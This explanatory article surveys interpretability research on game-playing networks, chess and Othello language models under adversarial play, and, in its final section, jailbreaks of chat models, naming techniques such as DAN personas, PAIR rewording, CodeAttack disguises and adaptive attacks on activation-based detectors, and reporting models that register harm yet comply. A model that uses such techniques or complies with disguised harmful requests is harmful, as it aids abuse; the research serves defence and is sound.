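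Leela's newer networks use a design called Chessformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) argues that distant squares affect each other more in chess than in Go, and that convolution handles this poorly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new design lets the network adjust which squares it relates to each other as the position changes. The design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger (Elo is the standard measure of playing strength), and Leela later won three online tournaments that included Stockfish.

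Monroe and colleagues also looked for concepts in a related model that predicts human moves, and found units for forks, pins and many less familiar patterns. They call this work preliminary, and it does not examine known weaknesses. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) draws on Sandmann's findings to train a Chessformer network further, though those findings come from a smaller Leela network.

### A position that beginners can judge

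A fortress is a position in which one side has far fewer pieces but the other side cannot break through. The mathematician Roger Penrose popularised an extreme example. The board's columns run a to h from White's left, and its rows run 1 to 8 from White's side.

- White, to move, has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6.
- Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a7, b6, c5, b4 and a3.

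By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, pawn 1), Black is ahead by 33 to 4. But Black's queen, rooks and pawns are jammed on the left of the board and cannot move. The king is stuck too, because White's pawn on c6 guards b7, its only exit. Only Black's three bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares. White's king and pawns are on light squares, so the bishops cannot attack them. If White keeps moving the king from one light square to another, the game is a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. White must avoid capturing a rook, because that would free Black's pieces.

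Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, gave this position to a version of AlphaZero. Its policy assigned roughly equal probability to every legal move, its value output predicted a win, and its search predicted a loss. This version scored 3.64% on a set of 53 fortresses and similar positions, with a million search steps per position.

The researchers then let AlphaZero start self-play games from these positions, without showing it the solutions, and its score rose to 96.23%. When they trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the others, it scored 88.24%. But when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it scored only 11.76%. AlphaZero's design can therefore handle fortresses, but what it learns from one does not transfer well to another that looks different. KataGo also generalized poorly to new kinds of ring.

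### A team of players as a defence

Zahavy and colleagues' main remedy was a team of AlphaZero players with different styles. Up to ten players share one network, and an extra input tells the network which player it is. All but one earn a reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. Each player searches the position, and a fixed rule uses the players' estimates of the outcome to choose among them.

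The team was about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. With the largest training and search budget, it solved 9.16% more of a set of hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts than its main player did alone. On the fortress set, it solved 0.61% fewer than that player, a difference within the margin of error. A selector that always picked a player with the right answer, if there was one, would have solved 4.41% more than the main player. The team did solve two well-known Penrose positions.

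The researchers chose this defence because diverse groups of people often solve problems better, and because their experiments suggested that AlphaZero explores too little and generalises poorly to unfamiliar positions. They did not first establish what the network fails to represent. A reward for placing pieces differently in ordinary games does not specifically encourage any player to learn about fortresses. The selection rule has a related problem because it relies on the players' evaluations, which fortresses distort.

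Crystal, an engine derived from Stockfish, detects fortresses with ordinary code, much as KataGo detects ladders. This addresses the weakness but doesn't show how a network represents fortresses.

### Equivalent positions with different evaluations

Engines also give different values to positions that should have the same value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero on pairs of such positions, which it evaluates on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In one check they rotated or reflected boards without pawns, which makes no difference to the game. In another they swapped the two players' positions. They also compared evaluations before and after a forced move, and before and after the move Leela recommended.

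| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that reduced the chance to zero. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for bad cases turned up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed every type of check.

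Leela may do best when the players are swapped because its input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, as Jenner and colleagues explain. The network therefore does not have to learn that symmetry, but it does have to learn that rotating a board without pawns gives an equivalent position, and such boards are rare in real games. The comparison is only suggestive, because the rotation test used artificial positions and the swap test used real ones.

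In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) produced similar contradictions in Go and in NoGo, a related game, but did not test chess. They added one or two stones that do not change who is winning, usually inside territory that one player already controls. They used a strong engine to check that the position's value had not changed.

With two added stones, KataGo played a losing move in positions from 58% of the games tested when it used 50 search steps. In one position, it saved four of its own stones when it could have captured a large white group. Amateur players confirmed that 90% of the examples they reviewed were obvious mistakes.

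### What an experiment on fortresses would need

None of these works uses probing or intervention to trace fortresses, failed consistency checks or the effect of added stones to a concept. Fluri's and Lan's pairs would suit such a study, because the position's value stays the same within each pair while the network's evaluation changes.

The lists of concepts that researchers have found do not help much in explaining these weaknesses. A list can include only what someone looked for, and Stockfish 8's main terms do not include fortresses. Even when a concept is on the list, the network might compute it by a rule that works in ordinary games but fails in a fortress. Mobility is a plausible example, since Black's bishops in the Penrose position move freely but can achieve nothing.

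An experiment could start with pairs of positions that differ only in whether the fortress holds. Moving Black's bishop from g3 to h3 in the Penrose position puts it on light squares, where it can attack White's pawns and help Black break through. The material stays the same, but the result changes from a draw to a loss for White. The experimenters would need many such pairs from several kinds of fortress, and would have to verify each result by analysis, because engines cannot label them reliably.

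They could then train probes at every layer to tell positions that hold from positions that do not, and test them on kinds of fortress left out of the training. Zahavy's work suggests a useful comparison: a copy of AlphaZero that has practised on fortresses. If the probes succeed in that copy but fail throughout the ordinary network, the concept is probably absent from the ordinary one. If they succeed in both, the ordinary network may have the concept without using it. If its readings follow some simpler property, such as how many pawns are blocked, and its evaluations go wrong in the same places, it probably misrepresents the concept.

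Experimenters could test the last two possibilities by overwriting the ordinary network's representation of whether a fortress holds, from "holds" to "fails" and the reverse. They should first check which fortresses current engines still misjudge, since Zahavy's results date from 2023 and Leela's networks have improved considerably since then.

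## Chess-playing language models: a readable board that the model may not use

A language model trained on chess game records receives only a list of moves, such as e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, and learns to predict the next one. Unlike a chess engine, it is not given the position. But whether a knight can move to f3 depends on where earlier moves left the pieces, so a model that reliably plays legal moves would seem to need an internal representation of the board.

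Researchers have often used probes to read the board position from chess-playing language models. When a model plays an illegal move, a natural explanation is that its internal board is wrong. If so, an attacker who makes the board less accurate should cause more illegal moves, and training that makes it more accurate should prevent them.

### Boards inside Othello and chess models

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this kind of research because any list of moves determines the position exactly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) then examined the internals of a model that plays a simpler game, Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board, and the trapped discs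 change colour.

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply memorised games.

A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer of the model, while a probe with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained the difference in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe for those labels was right on 99.6% of squares. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and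 Black is about to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is about to move. Its colour therefore depends on whether two facts match, a pattern no linear probe can detect.

Li and colleagues also edited the board by changing the activations until the probe read a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and the method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by adding one vector at each layer. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg changed several squares at once with almost no errors in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), though they chose the strength of the edit separately for each test case.

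The board encoded in Othello-GPT affects its moves, but other factors may too. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct set of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model has shortcuts for positions with few empty squares.

Other language models besides Othello-GPT also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on 16 million human chess games from the public site Lichess. The larger model, with 16 layers, played legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares in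 the trained model and 74.7% in an untrained copy, where the score was helped by the many squares that are usually empty.

Karvonen then found a piece the model was about to move and deleted it from the internal board, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal with the piece missing from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, moves were illegal mostly because the model still output moves for that piece. The edit also blurred the model's record of other pieces. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders as tools for editing the activations of a chess-playing transformer.

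### Legal moves without a coherent world

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that accurate probes and legal moves are not enough to show that a model has learned how its world works. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

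They proposed comparing longer continuations. The model should accept the same continuations after two lists of moves if both lead to the same position, and different ones if they lead to different positions.

The main test used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A transformer trained on shortest routes gave a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe on its last layer identified the current intersection 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same place, the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 for treating them alike. Replacing 1% of the model's turns with random valid ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

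Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well, which agrees with the editing experiments, but the version trained on championship games did badly, although the usual measures had shown little difference between them. So a board that probes can read may be part of a coherent model of the game in one network but not in another.

### Playing against the model

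Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested this doubt adversarially in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if it selects a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. A single counterexample shows that a model is not sound. A sound model need not consider every legal move.

They trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each was a 12-layer transformer with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Three of the datasets contained 500,000, two million and ten million random legal games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, eight million games played by Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

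The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Most moves have two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination. The second objective trained the model to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every legal destination for the piece it had chosen. The other two objectives each combined one of these with board prediction.

The attacker plays White and must make legal moves. It succeeds if the model, playing Black, replies with an illegal move or predicts that the game has ended when it has not. Each attacker played 1,000 games against each model, starting from different ten-move openings taken from the model's training data.

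The strongest attacker looks one move ahead. For each of its legal moves, it finds the model's most probable illegal reply, then plays the move that makes that probability highest. A second attacker plays the move that maximises the error of a linear probe that decodes the board from the model's last layer. A third, adapted from Vafa and colleagues' detours, plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity also have White play at random or play the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability.

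The model trained on ten million random games with standard next-token prediction made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games.

| How White chooses its moves | Attack succeeds | Through an illegal move | Through a false ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| Maximises the probe's error | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% |
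| Least likely according to the model | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% |
| Most likely according to the model | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% |

If errors in the board that the probe reads caused the model's mistakes, an attack that maximises those errors should work well. The attacker made the probe's readings worse but succeeded less often than random play. The same was true for all 12 models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board the probe reads has only a weak causal link to the model's moves.

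The breakdown by type of failure makes the comparison with random play less convincing. Illegal moves and false endings account for nearly all the probe-based attacker's successes, but only 25.7 percentage points of random play's 67.3% success rate. The rest of random play's successes probably come from very long games. Many of the models suddenly become unreliable after 150 moves, the limit in their training data. Games against random play lasted 107 moves beyond the opening on average, compared with 44 against the probe-based attacker. Some of random play's successes may therefore have little to do with White's moves.

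If we count only illegal moves and false endings, the probe-based attacker succeeds about twice as often as random play. It also causes slightly more illegal moves. But playing moves to which the model assigns low probability causes nearly twice as many illegal moves without using the probe. The probe-based attacker may therefore do somewhat better than random play just because it leads to unusual positions.

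### Does a wrong board explain the illegal moves?

A more direct test is to check whether the model's illegal moves would be legal on the model's board. For example, the model might move a rook through a square that is empty on its board but really holds a pawn. If board errors cause the illegal moves, most of those moves should be legal on the model's board.

Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves that the probe-based attacker caused would have been legal on the board the probe read. For the model in the table, only 14.4% would have been. (The paper's text describes this ratio the other way round, but its caption and conclusion support this reading.) The other 85.6% were illegal on both the real board and the probe's board, so errors in the probe's board cannot by themselves explain them. The share that would have been legal was higher for models trained on less data, reaching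 38.6% with 500,000 random games, so board errors may matter more in weaker models.

The researchers also compared the direction in the last layer's activations that would most improve the board reading with the direction that would most improve the prediction of the next move. In all 24 models, the two were nearly at right angles, so a small change that helps one task should do little for the other. This is weaker evidence, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are usually nearly at right angles too. The average might also hide a connection that involves only a few squares at a time.

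Balogh and Jelasity say in their abstract that the extracted boards have no causal role in most of the models. That claim is stronger than their experiments justify because, unlike Karvonen and the Othello researchers, they never edited the board to see whether the moves changed.

### A probe on the last layer

Their probe read only the last layer, so it may also have missed a more accurate representation of the board in an earlier one. In Karvonen's 16-layer model, probes recovered the board most accurately at layer 12 and less accurately at the end. A model might compute the position in its middle layers, use it to find legal moves, and keep only part of it afterwards.

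This objection is serious because of how transformers are designed. After the last layer, the model takes only one simple step to produce its prediction, which leaves little room to work out legal moves from a board. When it then chooses a destination square, it can use the activations that earlier layers computed for the preceding moves, but not the last layer's output. The model is therefore unlikely to use the last-layer board to determine where a piece can go. The Othello edits that changed the models' moves covered several layers.

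Labeling pieces as white or black may have made the probe less accurate. Nanda and colleagues had found that a linear probe works better when it distinguishes the player about to move from the opponent. In the model trained on ten million random games, the probe was right on 95.5% of squares, or about three errors per board. Its accuracy was only 88.1% on squares that held a piece or where it predicted one. An attacker that confuses this probe might not affect a more accurate representation of the board in the model's middle layers.

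Experiments on models trained to predict the board address part of this objection. Probes on these models' last layer recover the board almost perfectly in ordinary positions, yet the probe-based attacker was no more effective against them. Against the model trained on ten million random games with next-token prediction, the attacker succeeded in 52.8% of games, and only 5.1% of the illegal moves it caused would have been legal on the probe's board. Poor probe accuracy therefore doesn't explain why the attack is weak, though the probe's location still might.

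The probe can read the position from the last layer, but the model's moves do not follow it, which fits the diagnosis of an unused concept. The model may still use another copy of the board. To test this, one could take games that the strongest attacker won and write the correct position into the middle layers. If the model then chose legal moves, its board had been wrong, but if it still chose illegal ones, the fault would more likely be in how it uses the board to choose a move.

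### Teaching the model to predict the board

If illegal moves occur because the model's internal representation of the board is missing or inaccurate, one defence is to train the model to predict the board as well as the next move. Two papers gave some reason to expect this to work. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* found that access to the position during training helps when data are scarce. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) reports that adding a probe's error to the training objective of recurrent networks also made their main predictions more accurate, and that the benefit kept growing as the weight on the probe's error increased.

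Balogh and Jelasity attached a linear probe to the last layer and trained it together with the model to predict the board. Its predictions became nearly perfect, but this did little to improve the model's soundness. With ten million random games and next-token prediction, the strongest attacker succeeded in 97.2% of games without board prediction and 97.6% with it. With 500,000 games, it succeeded in 99.6% either way, so board prediction was no more useful when data was scarce.

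Some of the other comparisons are more favourable to board prediction. For the same model trained on ten million games, it reduced the success rate of the attacker that plays unlikely moves from 51.6% to 39.4%, although random play succeeded slightly more often. On the Lichess data, board prediction helped most when games began with 60 random legal moves. It then reduced the strongest attacker's success rate from 86.4% to 79.7%, and that of random play from 49.5% to 34.3%. But Balogh and Jelasity trained only one model for each combination of dataset and objective, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation in training.

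This experiment tests only one way of teaching the model the board. Training a probe on the last layer rewards the model for representing the board position there, but nothing requires the model to use that representation when it chooses a move. The same method worked better in a recurrent network, perhaps because the activations at one step feed into the next. A fairer test of the defence in a transformer would place the probe in a middle layer, so that later layers can use what the model learns from it.

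*Chess-World-Model* (2026) offers a benchmark of ten million games in which the task is to track the board. It should help researchers find model designs that do this accurately, but a model can track the board well and still play illegal moves.

### Errors about rules

The illegal moves suggest another reason why a better board might not help. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures into seven types, and only two clearly point to a wrong board: trying to move a piece from an empty square and trying to move an opponent's piece. The most common failures of every model included choosing a piece that cannot legally move, perhaps because it is blocked or the player must deal with a check. Another common group included jumping over pieces and moving the king next to the opposing king. The strongest attacker caused more of these rule-related errors than the other attackers.

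Models trained on random games made most of their rule-related errors with the king. A king may not move to a square that an enemy piece attacks, so the model has to work out which squares each enemy piece attacks. It could represent every piece's position correctly and still get this wrong. The missing or misrepresented concept might therefore be attacked squares rather than piece positions. However, an error about the position of one distant bishop could also make an illegal king move look safe. Probes for attacked squares, run on positions where the model makes an illegal king move, could help distinguish these explanations.

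The closest experiment so far also uses Othello. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) ran Othello-GPT on games containing illegal moves and trained linear probes on its activations after each move. The probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could also tell apart three kinds of illegal move: those to an occupied square, those that trap no discs, and those that would have been legal for the other player. So the model's activations contain information about rules as well as positions. Cao and colleagues leave open whether this information affects the moves the model chooses.

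### What made the models sounder

More training data reduced illegal moves much more reliably than board prediction did. Against models trained on random games with next-token prediction, the strongest attacker caused an illegal move in 84.2% of games when the training set had 500,000 games, 69.5% when it had two million, and 44.5% when it had ten million. The attacker's overall success rate hardly fell, because false endings became more common as illegal moves became rarer.

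Training on all legal moves at once also helped, but the benefit appears in the length of the games, not in the overall success rates. When both models were trained on ten million random games, the strongest attacker succeeded in 99.2% of games against this model, slightly more than against the ordinary one, but the games lasted 81 moves on average instead of 52. The model often failed once a game exceeded the length it had trained on. Adding board prediction extended the average game to 95 moves, but with only two million training games it shortened the average from 35 moves to 30.

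GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each place in the sequence, and those for later places had little or no training. This is a simpler explanation for the failures after 150 moves than that the models keep no board, even though the rules do not change with the length of the game. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiments with the design of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, which represents places differently. Some of those models could play legal moves beyond the limit, but they were less sound overall. The attackers ranked in much the same order.

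The models that looked soundest had learned next-token prediction from large collections of purposeful games. Against the Lichess model, the strongest attacker succeeded in only about 39% of games that began from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model avoided failures by moving play towards positions like those in its training data. When they replaced the openings with random legal moves, the attacker's success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60.

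Karvonen had seen a related drop in playing strength when games began with 20 random moves. His larger model's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a vector associated with highly rated players raised it to 43.2%, so part of the drop probably came from the model imitating weak players, whose games resemble these random openings. Such imitation could explain bad moves but not illegal ones, because even weak players' games in the training data contain only legal moves.

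## Jailbreaks: does the model miss the harm, or see it and comply?

When a chess-playing language model makes an illegal move, it may have represented the board incorrectly, or represented it correctly and not used that information. Similarly, when a general language model helps with a harmful request, it may have missed the harm, or recognized it and complied anyway. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply despite this training, for example by giving it a role to play, rewording the request or disguising it as computer code. New jailbreaks keep appearing as developers train models to resist the old ones, so researchers have looked for an underlying fault in how models represent harm.

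### Two explanations from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered two explanations in 2023 for why jailbreaks work. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the rest of a model's training. A model learns to read code, ciphers and rare languages from an enormous collection of text, but safety training may cover few of these forms, so the model may answer a harmful request written in one of them. The second, competing objectives, is that developers also train the model to follow instructions and be helpful, and a prompt can make those goals outweigh refusal.

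The two explanations suggest different patterns in the activations. If safety training did not cover an input, a probe that detects harm in plain requests might detect little harm in a disguised one. Harm would then be a misrepresented concept, encoded by a rule that works on plain requests and fails on disguised ones. If another goal outweighs refusal, the probe should still detect the harm, and harm would be an unused concept. But a model might represent the harm in a piece of code and still comply because nobody had trained it to refuse in that setting, so detecting harm in the activations is compatible with either explanation.

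### Computing a refusal direction

Most of this research uses something simpler than a trained probe. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set at a chosen layer and token, and subtract:

v = (mean h on harmful requests − mean h on harmless requests) / length of that difference.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. In a made-up example with three activations, the averages are (2.0, 1.0, 1.0) for harmful requests and (0.5, 1.0, −1.0) for harmless ones. The difference is (1.5, 0, 2.0), and dividing it by its length, 2.5, gives v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The reading for a new prompt with activations h is v·h. Harmful requests average 2.0 on this scale and harmless ones −0.5, so a prompt with a reading of 1.0 is somewhat closer to the harmful average.

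Arditi and colleagues computed such a direction in 2024 from activations at the end of the prompt. Removing it from the activations made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They found this in 13 chat models, and the direction became known as the refusal direction.

These interventions show that the direction affects behaviour, but they do not show what it represents. The model refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the two sets differed in both harmfulness and refusal, and the direction could represent either.

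### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to separate the two. Chat models receive a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark its end. Early experiments suggested that refusal forms at these tokens, so the researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

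The researchers first used plain requests with no jailbreaks. The informative cases were the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the model's internal representations of these requests grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model answered or refused. Of the nearby tokens the researchers checked, only the last token of the instruction showed the grouping by harm in every model.

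A difference of means at the end of the instruction therefore gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 this direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers the objection that the activations at the end of the prompt might also encode harm, and that the model's mistakes might be cases where it misjudged the harm. To test this, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. This reverses the usual pattern, because the correct response to a harmful request is now the word that sounds like agreement.

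Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction produced "No" for both requests. The test is convincing evidence that the harmfulness direction represents something other than refusal, because adding a direction that merely caused refusal would have favoured "No". It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because a general push towards "No" would hide any change.

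The researchers then tested three kinds of jailbreak: optimised strings of characters, persuasion, and ready-made templates. Refusal readings fell overall, but harm readings stayed high for some of the prompts. The researchers also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a prompt by its harm reading. It caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had worked on Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot harmful text, caught 17.8%. So in about three-quarters of these cases, the harm showed up in the model's activations and the model still complied.

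*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that training a model to accept harmful instructions has little effect on its internal representation of harm. So training can change whether a model refuses a harmful instruction without much changing whether it detects the harm, as we would expect if refusal and harm detection are separate.

### Missed in the request, detected in the answer

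Chua and colleagues extended the method to the model's answers. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and checked that the same structure appears in five families of models. In Llama, the harm and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. At layer 27, the researchers measured the effect of three successful jailbreaks: DAN, which gives the model a persona; PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewording the request; and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task.

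| Jailbreak | Harm reading at the end of the request | Refusal reading at the end of the prompt | Harm reading during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | high | low | high |
| PAIR | negative | high | high |
| CodeAttack | low, near harmless prompts | low, near harmless prompts | moderate |

Chua and colleagues took readings during the answer by averaging the activations over its first 32 tokens and computing new directions from harmful, harmless and refusing answers. With DAN and PAIR, the harm reading was as strong as for openly harmful answers. The refusal reading also recovered, but the model kept writing. Because a harmful answer contains harmful text, the harm reading may reflect only the topic of what the model has just written, though a defence could still use it.

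PAIR jailbreaks are puzzling because they strongly activate the refusal direction, yet the model complies. If adding this direction causes refusal, the model should also refuse prompts that already activate it. Either something else in the prompt outweighs the refusal signal, or the direction at layer 27 represents a tendency to refuse that later layers can override.

### Readings from layer to layer

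Measurements of individual components support the idea that another signal outweighs refusal. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models. In Llama-2-7b, they measured the attention head that contributes most to refusing and the one that contributes most to agreeing. Attention heads move information between tokens. Under PAIR, the refusal head was as active as for an openly harmful request, but the agreement head was almost as active as for a harmless one. This pattern resembles Wei's competing objectives. Under DeepInception, which nests the request inside layers of fiction, the refusal head's activity fell to a tenth of its usual level.

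The same study trained three types of probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at each layer. In Llama-2-7b, their accuracy approached 99% from about layer 10 onward. The probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in the first ten layers, where they are less reliable. In the last ten layers, they still classified jailbreaks based on fiction, code or a rewritten scenario as safe, but came to classify those from PAIR and AutoDAN (which evolves prompts by trial and error) as harmful.

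This seems to contradict the negative harm reading Chua's team found for PAIR, but the probes in *JailbreakScope* were probably detecting refusal. They read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao's team found refusal instead of harm. When *JailbreakScope* translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three probe types gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" or "cannot" at the other. If the probes were detecting refusal, the two studies agree that PAIR leaves the refusal signal largely in place.

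Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, describe a "recognition–enforcement gap", in which activations register harm partway through the network but later layers fail to act on it. They trained small probes, each with a hidden layer, to detect harm at every layer of seven Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes reached accuracies of up to 99%. In the smaller models, adding a reassuring phrase before a harmful prompt often left detection high in early layers but lowered it in late layers.

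Liu and colleagues also compared each harmful prompt with a reworded version. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, when the rewording changed the meaning or framing, the two prompts' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.8 through the middle layers. After layer 25 it dropped below 0.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that the late layers override refusal, much as the late layers of Leela Chess Zero override a winning sacrifice. The drop alone does not establish this, because late layers prepare the next word. The first word of a refusal differs from the first word of an answer, so the activations should diverge whatever caused the model to comply.

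The probes may also have learned something narrower than harm. Their training set contained 1,000 sexually explicit image descriptions and 1,000 similarly structured, harmless descriptions of home scenes. In one model the probe already worked well after a single layer, which suggests that it relied heavily on vocabulary. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the information their probes find.

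In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts at each layer, then used the results to choose layers to skip. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusals had been removed, skipping those layers blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. The model had no working refusal to restore, so skipping the layers may have blocked jailbreaks by disrupting how the model processed them. The result therefore does not show that those layers ignore harm. In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a finer version of this approach, in which researchers follow harm readings through the layers and then switch off individual neurons to see which ones affect refusal.

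### Where the concept seems unused, and where it seems missing

All of these models represent harm, since simple methods detect it in plain requests with high accuracy. The question is how each kind of jailbreak affects that representation.

In persona and persuasion jailbreaks, harm seems to be a concept the model represents but doesn't use. The activations encode it at the end of the request in most of the cases measured, and the model complies because the refusal signal is weak. Zhao's interventions provide causal evidence for this, although they used plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

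The model seems to miss the harm in requests disguised as code, which suggests a misrepresented concept. In Chua's measurements, these prompts looked like harmless ones, and in *JailbreakScope* a similar attack looked safe at every layer. PAIR is a mixed case because the model seems to miss the harm in the reworded request but still produces a refusal signal, perhaps in response to suspicious wording. DeepInception is harder to classify because its only measurements come from probes that may detect refusal rather than harm.

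A low reading along one harmfulness direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the harm at all. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* notes that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do. The researchers computed their directions from plain requests, so the model might represent the harm in a piece of code along a direction that nobody computed. A probe trained on several kinds of disguise and tested on another might detect that harm.

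### Detectors that read the activations

If a model registers harm and complies anyway, a detector that reads its activations should catch prompts that get past its refusals. Latent Guard's result on persuasion supports this, as does Liu and colleagues' Sentinel, a detector that combines several layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, Sentinel classified 90.5% of prompts correctly, averaged over four collections of harmful text. The same model was right 64.7% of the time when asked to judge the prompts itself. Part of the gap may come from different standards of harm, because Sentinel learned from labelled examples. Liu and colleagues report that Sentinel's accuracy stayed above 94% against adaptive attacks, while that of other detectors fell below 70%.

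JBShield computes one direction for harmful content and another for the presence of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both readings pass a threshold. The reported success rate of attacks against it was 0% in some settings, but Derya and Sunar (2026) found in *Revisiting JBShield* that adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded up to 53.4% of the time.

Their rebuilt detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, compares the activations with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, which gives 15 readings for each prompt. It then measures how unusual the combination is:

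d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Here f is the list of readings, μ is their average over ordinary prompts, and Σ records how much each reading varies and which ones rise and fall together. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, can flag a prompt even when no single reading is extreme. Suppose two readings each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with both readings 0.1 above average has a distance of about 1.0. If one is 0.1 above and the other 0.1 below, the distance is about 4.5, because the two layers' readings normally rise and fall together.

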